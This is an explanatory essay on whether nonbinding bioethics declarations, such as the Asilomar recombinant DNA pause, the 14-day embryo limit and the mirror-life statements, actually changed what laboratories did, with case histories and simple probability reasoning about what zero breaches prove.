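# Did Nonbinding Bioethics Declarations Change What Laboratories Did?

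## What nonbinding bioethics texts are, and how to tell whether one changed behavior

Nonbinding bioethics texts are declarations, codes and conference statements about how scientists should treat research subjects, human embryos and human genes. No court can punish a scientist merely for ignoring one. The best-known early example is the Nuremberg Code, a set of ten conditions for experiments on people that American judges issued in 1947 at the trial of Nazi doctors. Doctors' associations, academies of science and United Nations bodies have written many more since, and the pace has picked up. Romano, Boggio and Almqvist (2019), in *The Governance of Human (Germline) Genome Modification*, count at least 61 ethics reports and statements between 2015 and early 2018.

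It is hard to establish whether these texts changed what laboratories did. A lack of breaches is not enough to show that they did, because the experiments might have been impossible, illegal, too expensive or unattractive anyway. The texts on cloning and on gene-edited babies went years at a stretch without a breach, but that could have happened even if they had no effect. The same problem applies to the largely voluntary safety promises that companies building the most capable AI models have published.

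These are the main texts, with the body that issued each and the people it was meant for:

| Year | Text | Issuer | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Nuremberg Code | US military tribunal that tried Nazi doctors | Anyone who experiments on people |
| 1964 | Declaration of Helsinki (revised several times since) | World Medical Association | Physicians who do research on people |
| 1975 | Asilomar conference statement | Scientists at a meeting in California | Scientists who splice DNA from different organisms |
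| 1997 | Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights | Member states of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency | Mainly governments |
| 2005 | UN Declaration on Human Cloning | UN General Assembly | Governments |
| 2015 | Statement of the first international gene-editing summit | Summit's organizing committee | Scientists and clinicians |
| 2018 | Statement of the second summit | Summit's organizing committee | Scientists and clinicians |
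| 2023 | Statement of the third summit | Summit's organizing committee | Scientists, clinicians and governments |

The last column matters because a biologist could follow the Asilomar statement on her own as soon as she read it, while the 2005 cloning declaration is an appeal to governments and affects a laboratory only if a parliament or ministry acts on it.

### Cloning, gene editing and ethics committees

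Cloning makes a genetic copy. A scientist replaces an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all the DNA, with the nucleus of an ordinary body cell. If the egg develops, the embryo carries the DNA of whoever supplied the body cell. Placing that embryo in a womb to make a child is called reproductive cloning, while taking stem cells from it in a dish, with no pregnancy, is called research cloning.

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place. CRISPR, the tool that made it cheap, comes from bacteria. *A New Governance Approach to Regulating Human Genome Editing* (Conley, Davis and colleagues, 2020) explains that bacteria store scraps of DNA from viruses that have attacked them. When the same virus returns, copies of those scraps made of RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, guide a cutting enzyme to the matching stretch of the virus. In the laboratory, researchers supply an RNA that matches the human gene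 they want to change. The enzyme cuts there, and when the cell repairs the cut, it can disable the gene or take up a new sequence.

Whether descendants can inherit a genetic edit depends on which cells are edited. Somatic cells make up the organs and tissues that play no part in reproduction, so a change in them ends with the patient. Germline cells are eggs, sperm and the cells of a very early embryo, and a child born from an edited one can pass the change to descendants. In embryo editing research, scientists edit an embryo and study it but never transfer it to a womb. Heritable editing starts when someone uses the edited cell or embryo for a pregnancy. Both involve much of the same lab work, so a group that does the research already has much of the skill needed for heritable editing, the forbidden step.

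Scientists usually need the consent of gatekeepers, such as funders, journals and ethics committees, to work or win recognition. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, is a panel that must approve a study on people before it starts.

### Soft law and hard law

Lawyers call all the texts in the table soft law, meaning rules or principles about what people should do that carry no legal penalty. Hard law consists of rules that a court or regulator can enforce, such as statutes and binding treaties. In *Human Gene Editing*, a survey of how countries regulate the technique, Isasi treats the two as instruments that often complement and reinforce each other.

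One way nonbinding texts, or soft law, can change behavior is by becoming binding. In December 1948, 48 of the 58 members of the United Nations voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and none voted against it. It was not legally binding at the time, but governments kept citing it and copied parts of it into their constitutions. Over time, as Romano and colleagues recount, it became customary international law, the body of rules that states follow out of a sense of legal duty.

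A guideline can also gain some legal force when a statute relies on it. Chinese biosecurity laws require researchers to comply with ethical principles but leave the content of those principles to guidelines from government agencies. That legal force may not be very strong, since *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology* finds that the system still lacks hard constraints and relies mainly on self-discipline.

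No comprehensive global treaty covers genome editing. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* (Bao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the international rules as mainly soft law, which experts can write quickly and adjust while the science is unsettled, but which depends on national governments and institutions to put it into practice.

This mixing makes it harder to assign credit. If a parliament passes a ban after a declaration, and the ban stops an experiment, the declaration deserves part of the credit if it led to the ban, but none if the parliament would have passed the ban anyway. The laboratory's behavior can't show which happened, because it is the same in both cases.

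### Compliance and effect

Treaty scholars have struggled with the same problem, and their terms apply here. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, separates compliance, where behavior matches a rule, from effectiveness, where the rule caused a desired change in behavior. His clearest example of compliance without effectiveness is whaling. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Reported compliance was nearly perfect, though the Soviet Union seems to have falsified its figures, and the quotas changed almost nothing.

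Speed limits are the reverse case, because most drivers exceed them but they still appear to slow traffic. Montana came close to testing this experimentally when it replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably. Most residents drove much as before, but in the first months the share of motorists going over 80 miles per hour rose from 2% to 5%. Many of those drivers were visiting from other states.

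Under the "but-for" test in Meyer (2014), *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, a law is effective if the state would have behaved differently without it. High or low compliance can therefore accompany high or low effectiveness. Meyer objects that skeptics apply this lesson in only one direction. They refuse to conclude from states' compliance that a rule works, but they do conclude from some states' noncompliance that it fails.

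A declaration therefore constrained scientists if, without it, more of them would have done what it opposed, or would have done it sooner. Perfect obedience is not necessary for this, nor is it enough, since scientists might have acted the same way without the declaration.

We should expect plenty of obedience with little constraint, because the people who accept a rule often write it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrate this with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt music. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75%, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts few wrong notes in either place and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, not noticing that her own orchestras have switched to easier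 pieces. Governments, similarly, tend to choose treaties they can keep. Downs and colleagues propose judging an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it requires the parties to depart from what they would have done without it.

They also argue that deep agreements need enforcement. In their model of two countries that both start with 100% tariffs, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of much more than 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. A bioethics declaration carries no threat of retaliation. A scandal can ruin a scientist, but no one has threatened that in advance. Taken at face value, the model implies that people will follow declarations only where few were tempted to do otherwise to begin with.

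Raustiala gives some reasons to think this is too pessimistic. Governments around the North Sea made both binding and nonbinding commitments to cut marine pollution, and the nonbinding ones were far more ambitious and proved fairly effective. His explanation is that governments write cautious treaties because they dislike breaching them, and feel freer to set ambitious goals when nothing is binding. Similarly, a group of European states that made a nonbinding pledge to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 30% probably cut them by more than they would have without it. He concedes that this reading depends heavily on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. The North Sea pledges also had two advantages, since they were percentage cuts that anyone could check and senior officials regularly reviewed progress. Few bioethics declarations have come with anything like that review, so the North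 Sea case is evidence that soft law can work, but weaker evidence that a typical declaration does.

### Other reasons for restraint

If a laboratory holds back after a declaration, at least four other explanations compete with the text.

- The work was not yet possible. In 2020 an international commission set up after the second summit concluded that scientists could not yet edit human embryos efficiently and reliably without unintended changes, as Conley and colleagues report. That stops a careful scientist, though not necessarily a reckless one.
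- The law forbade it. More than forty countries regulate gene editing through some mixture of statutes, guidelines and funding policies, by Isasi's account, and where the rules are statutes, prison terms and fines are the standard penalties. In the United States, clauses in the federal budget prevent the drug regulator from even considering an application to start a pregnancy with a modified embryo.
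- Nobody would pay. American federal funding rules also limit some embryo research, Bao and colleagues note. Lack of money can produce flawless compliance by accident: after the Soviet economy collapsed, its successor states met many of their environmental treaties because their factories had stopped producing.
- Nobody wanted to do it. Most people would not commit murder if it were legal, as Raustiala observes, and plenty of scientists would find an experiment repugnant or pointless whether or not a committee had condemned it.

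The fourth explanation is the most awkward, because a text might change behavior by changing what scientists want. A researcher who trained under the Declaration of Helsinki may never want to experiment on patients without their consent, and may honestly report that the declaration did not influence them.

The other three change over time, as when a technique starts to work, a private donor appears, or a legislature passes a ban. A declaration's effect is therefore easiest to detect after the experiment becomes feasible and affordable but before a statute forbids it. Before then, laboratories could not have done the experiment anyway, and once a statute is in force, they may be refraining because of the law.

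### What zero breaches can prove

The fact that no laboratory crossed a line drawn by a text can be weak evidence that the text changed behavior. Suppose that 20 laboratories are able to cross the line, and that each would have the same chance, *p*, of doing so over some period without the text. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them crosses it is (1 − *p*)^20.

| Chance that each laboratory crosses | Chance that none of the 20 does |
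|---|---|
| 2% | 67% |
| 4% | 44% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 30% | 0.08% |

If the violation rate without a declaration is 10%, a record with no violations would still occur 12% of the time. If the rate is 2%, such a record would occur 67% of the time, so an observer should expect to see no violations even without a declaration.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the text stopped every laboratory and that it did nothing. If it stopped every laboratory, zero crossings are certain. If she knows that each laboratory had a 10% chance of crossing without the text, seeing zero crossings should raise her confidence that the text worked from 50% to about 89%. If the chance was 2%, her confidence should rise only to 60%. In practice she won't know which figure is right, and giving the two equal weight puts her at about 72%. Judging a declaration therefore depends mostly on finding out how many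 laboratories wanted to cross, and how badly. If each had a 30% chance of crossing without the text, the chance of zero crossings would be 1 in 1,250, so something must have held them back, though it could have been a law rather than the text.

A single breach is also weak evidence that a declaration failed. If 20 laboratories each have a 10% chance of crossing a line and a declaration cuts that chance to 2%, the expected number of crossings falls from 2 to 0.4, which is a large effect. Yet there is still a 33% chance that at least one laboratory crosses the line.

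Assuming that laboratories act independently overstates the evidence that the texts worked. Real laboratories share obstacles, and if one unsolved technical problem holds back all 20, their restraint counts as one piece of evidence. The calculation also assumes that crossings become known, but a public record showing none covers only the experiments that somebody disclosed or discovered.

### Signs of a real effect

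The best evidence would be a natural experiment like Montana's, with a rule in force in one place or period and absent in another that is otherwise similar. Bioethics declarations rarely allow this because they usually address all scientists or all governments at once, leaving no comparison group. The remaining option is to reconstruct individual decisions and ask what each scientist would probably have done without the declaration.

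The case that a text changed behavior would be strong if scientists who were able to do the work stopped at the limit the text set, gave the text as their reason, gave something up by stopping, and were not subject to any law restricting the work.

If scientists were able to do the work, impossibility can't explain why they held back. Technical difficulty is also an unlikely cause when experiments end just short of an arbitrary limit, such as the rule against growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days, because there is no particular reason for an obstacle to arise on that day. The scientists' stated reason for stopping links their restraint to a particular text rather than to general distaste. But that reason is easy to give, particularly after the fact, when citing a declaration makes a scientist look principled. Minutes, grant applications and letters from the time are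 therefore better evidence than later interviews.

A team's stated reason for stopping is believable when stopping required a sacrifice. A team that abandons a promising line of work, turns down money or lets a rival publish first has shown that it wanted to continue, while giving up something it had no plans to do shows nothing. Finally, if no law applied, fear of prosecution can't explain the change. Where a law does apply, the text may still have mattered, but the evidence has to come from how the law was made.

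Few cases are likely to show all four, but weaker evidence is still useful. For instance, if a journal or funder makes following a declaration a condition of publication or funding, scientists may comply without having read the declaration. The useful comparison is then between their behavior before and after the condition took effect.

### Texts that give cover

Besides restraining scientists or having no effect, a nonbinding text could make the act it discourages more likely. Raustiala notes in passing that international commitments may permit and legitimize what states already want to do, and there is no obvious reason why this wouldn't apply to scientists too. A statement that an experiment would be irresponsible *until* certain conditions hold gives a determined scientist a list of conditions he can claim to have met, and he can cite the statement's distinguished authors in his support.

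Signing a declaration also lets a minister appear to have dealt with a problem, which may remove the pressure for a statute. Isasi finds that appeals to dignity or warnings about eugenics in gene-editing rules often look like blanket rhetoric for political expediency, without explaining where the limits of acceptable use lie. Showing that declarations have actually displaced laws in this way would take evidence from particular parliaments.

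A harmful effect would be at least as hard to detect as a helpful one. If a badly worded statement doubled each of the 20 laboratories' chance of crossing, from 2% to 4%, there would still be a 44% chance that none of them crossed.

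## Pauses agreed among scientists, from recombinant DNA to mirror life

A text most directly changes what laboratories do when the people who run them write it and then keep to it. But a scientist who pauses her work while competitors continue may lose a discovery to them, so each will pause only if she expects the others to.

Some features of a pause make that expectation more reasonable. In a small field, people hear about one another's experiments and would probably notice if someone cheated. If the leaders, who have the most to gain from continuing, stop first, nobody can accuse them of trying to hold rivals back. When the list of forbidden experiments is short, everyone knows where the limit is and still has plenty of other work to do. If the pause has an end date, scientists only have to postpone those experiments, not give them up.

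The best-known pause, in 1974, had all of these features, although its end date was only the approximate date of a meeting. It covered certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms.

### From one experiment to a public letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join DNA from a monkey virus to bacterial DNA. The virus caused tumors in hamsters. Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz hoped to put the virus's genes into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course in New York, her instructor, Robert Pollack, worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes, and he telephoned Berg. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Berg asked other scientists what they thought and put off the experiment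 that fall. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during most of the controversy that followed.

The first scientist to stop did so because of a phone call and some conversations, three years before there was any written declaration to follow.

The problem soon became larger than one laboratory. Herbert Boyer in San Francisco and Stanley Cohen at Stanford developed a much easier way to join DNA, and Boyer described it at a conference in June 1973. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010) reports that only a slim majority wanted to make the request public. The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. Time's *Doomsday* reports that by then other scientists were requesting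 the materials they needed, and some of them planned the same kind of tumor virus experiment that Berg had given up. Their plans matter for judging the pause because they show that some laboratories did want to do the risky experiments.

The committee published its answer in *Science* in July 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to join the committee in putting off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee's members disagreed about a third, much larger category, which involved other animal DNA, and advised only that scientists weigh such work carefully.

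The signers also asked NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that nobody had demonstrated any danger, and that stopping would delay or even end some worthwhile research. The eleven signers included Boyer and Cohen, who were giving up a head start with their own technique.

### Who stopped, and how anyone could know

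The pause lasted about seven months, until February 1975. *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (Cook-Deegan, 1997), a paper for the US national bioethics commission, reports no known violations. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause "universally observed". *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for an AI research institute, agrees and adds that the organizers had not been sure it would hold. Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist who spoke at the 1975 meeting, also recalls in *The Lessons of Asilomar and the H5N1 “Affair”* (2012) that scientists observed it.

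"No known violations" is the more defensible wording because nobody inspected laboratories during those seven months and scientists did not have to register experiments. These accounts rest on the memories of people close to the events and on the absence of any known breach.

The lack of any known breach from 1974 is still some evidence that scientists observed the pause. Scientists run experiments like these in order to publish them, and the date in a paper or notebook would have exposed a violation. Historians, reporters and patent lawyers have since studied the early years of gene splicing in great detail. They found breaches of the later guidelines, so they would have had a fair chance of finding one from 1974.

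The best evidence comes from one scientist, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama. About a month after the letter appeared, he sent its signers a 16-page memorandum and distributed hundreds of copies to other biologists. Fredrickson records that he pledged to stop experiments of the first type "that I was currently engaged in" and not to start any of the second. Curtiss could do the work, named the letter as his reason, gave up experiments already under way and faced no law against them, which are the four signs of a real effect. He also put his pledge in writing at the time. But he was only one scientist, and more cautious than most, since he thought some of the restrictions should be tighter.

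Outside the United States, it is harder to attribute the pause to peers alone. Peterson notes that Britain's Medical Research Council, a government funder, essentially banned the experiments listed in the letter. The British public was nervous because a smallpox infection had escaped from a London laboratory the year before and killed two people. One commercial supplier of DNA-cutting enzymes enclosed a printed notice with a shipment, saying that it had supplied them on the understanding that nobody would use them for the listed experiments.

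This is good evidence that the letter delayed experiments that some laboratories wanted to do. But the delay was short, the letter covered only a narrow list of experiments, and competition to exploit the technique continued. In November 1974, in the middle of the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic methods (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

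In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met for three days at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide whether to end the pause. Berg later recalled that the debate changed because of a proposal to grade experiments by risk and match the precautions to the grade, so that nobody had to choose between allowing everything and banning everything. On the last evening a panel of lawyers explained what would happen in court if someone fell ill, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up in charge of the rules. In Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

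The next day, Berg called for a show of hands on a provisional statement that would let most work resume under safeguards. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the letter that started the pause. Cohen said he could not support a statement without seeing its wording.

The new NIH advisory committee met almost at once and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. NIH issued full guidelines in the summer of 1976, which sorted experiments by hazard and set the containment each required. Scientists had to follow them to keep their NIH grants. A request among colleagues had become a condition of funding in two years. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on the subject during those years and the next few, but none became law.

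NIH began loosening the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978, as evidence accumulated that the feared hazards were small. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the advisory committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the whole episode set research back by two or three years at most.

### The rat insulin gene and the Cline case

The guidelines had their first serious test in San Francisco in early 1977. Several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, meaning to copy it inside bacteria. They needed a vector, a small piece of DNA that carries the gene into the bacteria. In January the NIH committee provisionally approved a new and better vector, but nobody could use it until the NIH director had also certified it. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, heard about the approval by phone and apparently took it for permission.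 Cook-Deegan, who tells the story in detail, writes that the mistake was discovered at a laboratory meeting on February 4. Yet by early March Ullrich had confirmed that he had the gene.

On March 19, after the head of his laboratory had talked to the deputy director of NIH, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria, which contained the first mammalian gene ever cloned. After NIH certified an older vector, he repeated the work with it, and in May his superiors announced the result at a press conference without mentioning the first attempt. A reporter at *Science* made the first attempt public at the end of September. The university and NIH investigated and took no further action, although in the 1990s a federal judge in a patent case relied on facts that both investigations had missed.

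Yi sees little evidence in the commercial races of these years that anyone effectively regulated the technology. That seems right about the oversight, which depended on confused phone calls and an understaffed NIH office, but too harsh about the rules themselves. A leading laboratory threw away what it had been racing to obtain because the vector it had used lacked a certificate, though that vector turned out to be safer than the permitted alternative. This is hard to explain unless the guidelines mattered to the people involved.

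The timing also suggests why scientists might have kept quiet about anyone who broke the guidelines. In the spring of 1977 Congress was considering much stricter controls, and Cook-Deegan thinks the story could have led it to pass them. But fear of legislation also gave scientists a reason to follow the guidelines.

Martin Cline's breach was deliberate. He chaired a department at the University of California, Los Angeles, and wanted to treat inherited blood diseases by adding genes to patients' cells. In July 1980, while his university's ethics committee was still considering his proposal, he treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy. He used recombinant DNA after telling both patients that he would not. The Los Angeles committee rejected his proposal the day after he finished in Italy.

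He had broken both the NIH guidelines and the federal regulations on human subjects, which, unlike the guidelines, were law. NIH ended several of his grants early and for three years made him attach its investigators' report to new grant applications. He also resigned as chair. In Cook-Deegan's view, the main damage was to his reputation, and nearly all molecular biologists would still have recognized his name more than fifteen years later.

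The threat of losing grants did not stop Cline. An NIH scientist heard what he had done through rumors among blood specialists, not through an inspection, and the *Los Angeles Times* then confirmed the story. NIH, his funder, imposed much of the punishment.

### Peer pressure or grant money

The 1974 pause is the clearer test of peer pressure, because American scientists stopped before NIH had attached any condition to their grants. After February 1975, the effect of peer pressure is hard to separate from the effect of grant conditions. Walters thinks scientists were likely to follow the guidelines because they knew a breach could jeopardize their funding, most of which came from the federal government.

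The case of Charles Thomas at Harvard supports him to some extent. Thomas thought the dangers of recombinant DNA were imaginary and said so openly. When an environmental group discovered that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments, NIH held up his grants for that research for five months. Investigators concluded that the problem was the paperwork and that his laboratory had followed the guidelines throughout. Thomas had obeyed the rules without believing in the hazard, so he must have had some other reason, and money is an obvious candidate.

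The threat of losing NIH grants can't be the whole explanation, because companies followed the guidelines too, and most had no such grants to lose. Cook-Deegan suggests that scientists complied at first because they were worried about the risks, and later because they understood that a breach could turn the public against the whole field. Companies had the same reason to worry about Congress, and they could also be sued.

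He doubts that goodwill would have lasted under heavier rules. He compares the scientists to racing drivers, who will hold their positions for a few laps under a caution flag but would not accept a permanent limit on their engines. From the evidence, I think peer pressure was enough for seven months, but the guidelines probably needed the backing of grants and the threat of legislation to last for years.

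Funding also gives the government little influence over research it doesn't pay for, because that influence comes from the conditions attached to grants. For most of the period from 1974 to 1997, the United States refused to fund research on in vitro fertilization and much research on fetuses. The ban largely held, but the work moved to private clinics, where the federal rules didn't apply. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the field.

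### What the organizers left out

Many people have cited Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern themselves. Its critics object that the organizers got agreement by asking a narrow question and choosing who would answer it. Berg drew up the final invitation list, and the organizers excluded biological warfare and the genetic engineering of people from the agenda. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, complained that the discussion centered on experiments the participants wanted to do and ignored what companies or others might do with the technique.

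Some outsiders tried to take part. The organizers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist and a member of the activist group Science for the People. Peterson reports that he couldn't come and that the organizers turned down the younger scientist he suggested instead. His group then sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely by themselves and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. The participants received copies on the third day but never formally discussed it. Mertz, whose experiment had started the debate, is not on the list of participants.

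The organizers defend the narrow agenda by arguing that a wider one would probably have produced no agreement. They barely reached agreement on laboratory safety. The participants shared a technical vocabulary, so they could agree on which experiments needed which precautions, but it's difficult to imagine them settling the ethics of human genetic engineering before the meeting ended.

But the critics are right that compliance is less telling when scientists choose the rules themselves, since people tend to choose rules they can keep. The participants accepted limits on how they worked and how long they waited, but they never had to consider giving up the technology or its profits. Their compliance is therefore evidence that scientists will accept modest demands. It doesn't show that they would have accepted much larger ones.

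### The bird flu pause of 2012

The next prominent pause, in bird flu research, began after the main discovery. By late 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States had made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which raised the fear that similar viruses could spread between people. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to such work, which they later extended to about a year.

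Fouchier and Kawaoka gave up less than it might seem in the 2012 pause on H5N1 transmission research. They gave up follow-up experiments, but they already had their results, and both published them during the pause. Governments were also threatening to step in, so it is hard to tell how much of the restraint was voluntary.

When the researchers ended the pause in January 2013, they kept it in place for work in the United States or with American funding, because the US government had not yet decided its funding terms. The government introduced an extra review for such grants the next month. In October 2014 it stopped funding some experiments that could make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous, and it lifted that halt in December 2017. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, count this among the events that seem to show that scientists cannot regulate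 themselves, but they argue from the history of the NIH guidelines that self-regulation is feasible.

For the United States, then, the sequence resembles that of the 1970s. The scientists bought some time, and the funder took over.

### Mirror life

The newest case concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules in living things occur in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognize it, and it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

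In December 2024, nearly 40 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to research aimed at creating a mirror organism, ZME Science reported. The following February, at a meeting to mark fifty years since Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee has since recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, complained in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* that the major scientific bodies had not imposed one.

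At least one signer, the University of Minnesota synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working toward a mirror cell and changed course after studying the risks, *The Guardian* reported in December 2024. Like Berg, she stopped before a text was public, so her decision is evidence that the arguments were persuasive, but not that the call itself was.

For nearly everyone else, complying has so far meant giving up little. Experts generally expect a mirror organism to be at least a decade away, according to the United Nations University, and the biosecurity organization NTI writes in *Risky Business* that there is no clear scientific or medical reason to build one. The absence of mirror bacteria in 2026 is therefore almost no evidence that the call has worked.

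It isn't clear whether anyone is still trying to create mirror life. Several signers wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist with that long-term goal. In February 2026, however, the World Health Organization stated in its *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* that scientists had begun early work toward mirror bacteria. The signers and the WHO may be describing the same laboratories. Chemists make individual mirror molecules because the body breaks them down slowly and they could make useful drugs. Whether that counts as work toward a mirror bacterium depends on what the chemists intend to do next.

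The mirror life statement is weakest as a pause among peers because it names an end product, sets no end date, and its signers have yet to agree on which earlier steps to avoid. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA listed experiments that scientists could do that summer, and its signers promised a meeting within months. Work on the earlier steps toward mirror life continues. The UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material, as BBC Science Focus reported. If scientists hold back only from the final step, they will have little to give up for years, and by the time they have to give something up, many more laboratories may be able to take that step.

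## The 14-day limit on growing human embryos

Unlike the mirror life statement, the best-known rule for research on human embryos sets an exact limit. Since 1979, the rule has been that nobody should grow an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilization. Most versions now add that the work must stop sooner if the embryo develops a primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the spinal cord will later grow.

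Breaking the limit is a crime in Britain, but in the United States the limit is only guidance. Even so, a New York laboratory stopped an experiment at the limit in 2016 and cited the guidance as its reason. This is probably the best candidate in bioethics for a case where a nonbinding rule stopped scientists who could have continued.

### Why the limit is a number

In 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born through in vitro fertilization (IVF), a technique that also gave scientists a way to obtain embryos for research. The US health department's Ethics Advisory Board, in *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), cautiously supported such research on several conditions, including that nobody keep the embryos alive beyond 14 days. LeRoy Walters, the ethicist who also served on the NIH recombinant DNA committee, took part in the board's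 discussions and recalls in PBS's *Should We Study Human Embryos Beyond 14 Days?* that its members settled on 14 days although nobody had come close to growing an embryo that long.

The board pointed out that most fertilized eggs die anyway, citing an estimate that 37% survive to birth. Walters adds that an early embryo can still split into twins or merge with another embryo, which makes it hard to regard as one particular person. That possibility ends at about the time the primitive streak appears, around day 14.

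In Britain, a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock arrived at the same limit in 1984. It took evidence from about 300 experts and organizations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* notes that the committee never published this evidence or explained how it had affected the recommendations. The members knew they could not reconcile the moral views presented to them. Some people hold that an embryo has the full moral status of a person from fertilization, and others that it has none. Many think it gains moral status gradually, as *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* explains. Because a gradual process has no definite cutoff, the committee had to choose one.

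BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes Warnock's practical defense of choosing a number: "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records." If the rule had told scientists to stop when an embryo became an individual, each laboratory could have argued for its own stopping point. To check a 14-day limit, an ethics committee or a journal editor needs only two dates from a laboratory notebook. Limits on computing power in AI rules have the same advantage. The primitive streak is harder to check because someone has to look at the embryo and recognize it.

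### How the limit reached laboratories

The British Parliament put the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, which made it a crime to keep an embryo in the laboratory longer than 14 days. The act also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses embryo research. In 2016, PBS counted twelve countries where the limit was law and five where it was guidance.

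The United States was one of the five. An advisory panel to the NIH endorsed the limit in 1994, according to *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*, but Congress soon barred federal money for research that destroys embryos. The NIH had made the recombinant DNA guidelines a condition of its grants, but the ban left it with no grants in this field to which it could attach the limit. This makes the American case a cleaner test of nonbinding guidance than the recombinant DNA guidelines of the 1970s.

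In 2005 the National Academies, which advise the US government but are not part of it, issued guidelines for research on human embryonic stem cells. Scientists obtain these cells from embryos, so the guidelines also covered embryos and ruled out growing them past 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak. They asked every institution doing this work to set up a committee of scientists, ethicists and members of the public to review it. In 2006 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the field's professional society, included the same limit in its guidelines, which reached scientists in many countries.

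Neither body could punish anyone, but a university could adopt the guidelines as its own policy and discipline scientists who ignored them.

Before 2016, researchers could not grow human embryos in a dish long enough to reach the 14-day limit. The record was nine days, PBS reports, and most groups could not get past seven. Full compliance from 1979 to 2016 is therefore no evidence that the limit worked. The Harvard bioethicist Glenn Cohen told PBS that researchers had disagreed about the rule all along, but that nobody pushed the issue because it did not matter much.

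The limit may still have been easier to establish because legislatures and scientific societies adopted it before it would have stopped any scientist's experiment. By the time it could stop one, it was already law in a dozen countries and standard guidance elsewhere.

### The 2016 experiments

An embryo normally has to implant in the womb about a week after fertilization or it dies. Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz's laboratory at the University of Cambridge had found a way to grow mouse embryos through this stage in a dish, and adapted it to human embryos that IVF patients had donated. The researchers thawed each embryo, removed its outer coat and put it in a series of nutrient solutions. The embryo then attached to the bottom of the dish much as it would have to the womb.

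Shahbazi, Jedrusik and colleagues (2016) described the Cambridge results in *Self-organisation of the human embryo in the absence of maternal tissues*. They followed five embryos for up to 13 days, and three developed correctly. Most of their data came from another 59 embryos, which they studied up to day 11. Of these, 29 kept the cells that form the body, and nine began to form the cavity that later surrounds the fetus. The researchers stopped at day 13, citing the international 14-day limit.

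The New York team, led by Ali Brivanlou at Rockefeller University, published on the same day in May. Deglincerti, Croft and colleagues (2016) report in *Self-organization of the in vitro attached human embryo* that they thawed 91 embryos, of which 64 attached and 26 looked normal enough to analyze. They ended the experiment on day 14, citing the ISSCR's 2006 guidelines and the National Academies' guidelines, as revised in 2010. PBS reported that the team stopped on day 13, but the paper and Rockefeller University's *New method allows first look at key stage of human development* both give day 14.

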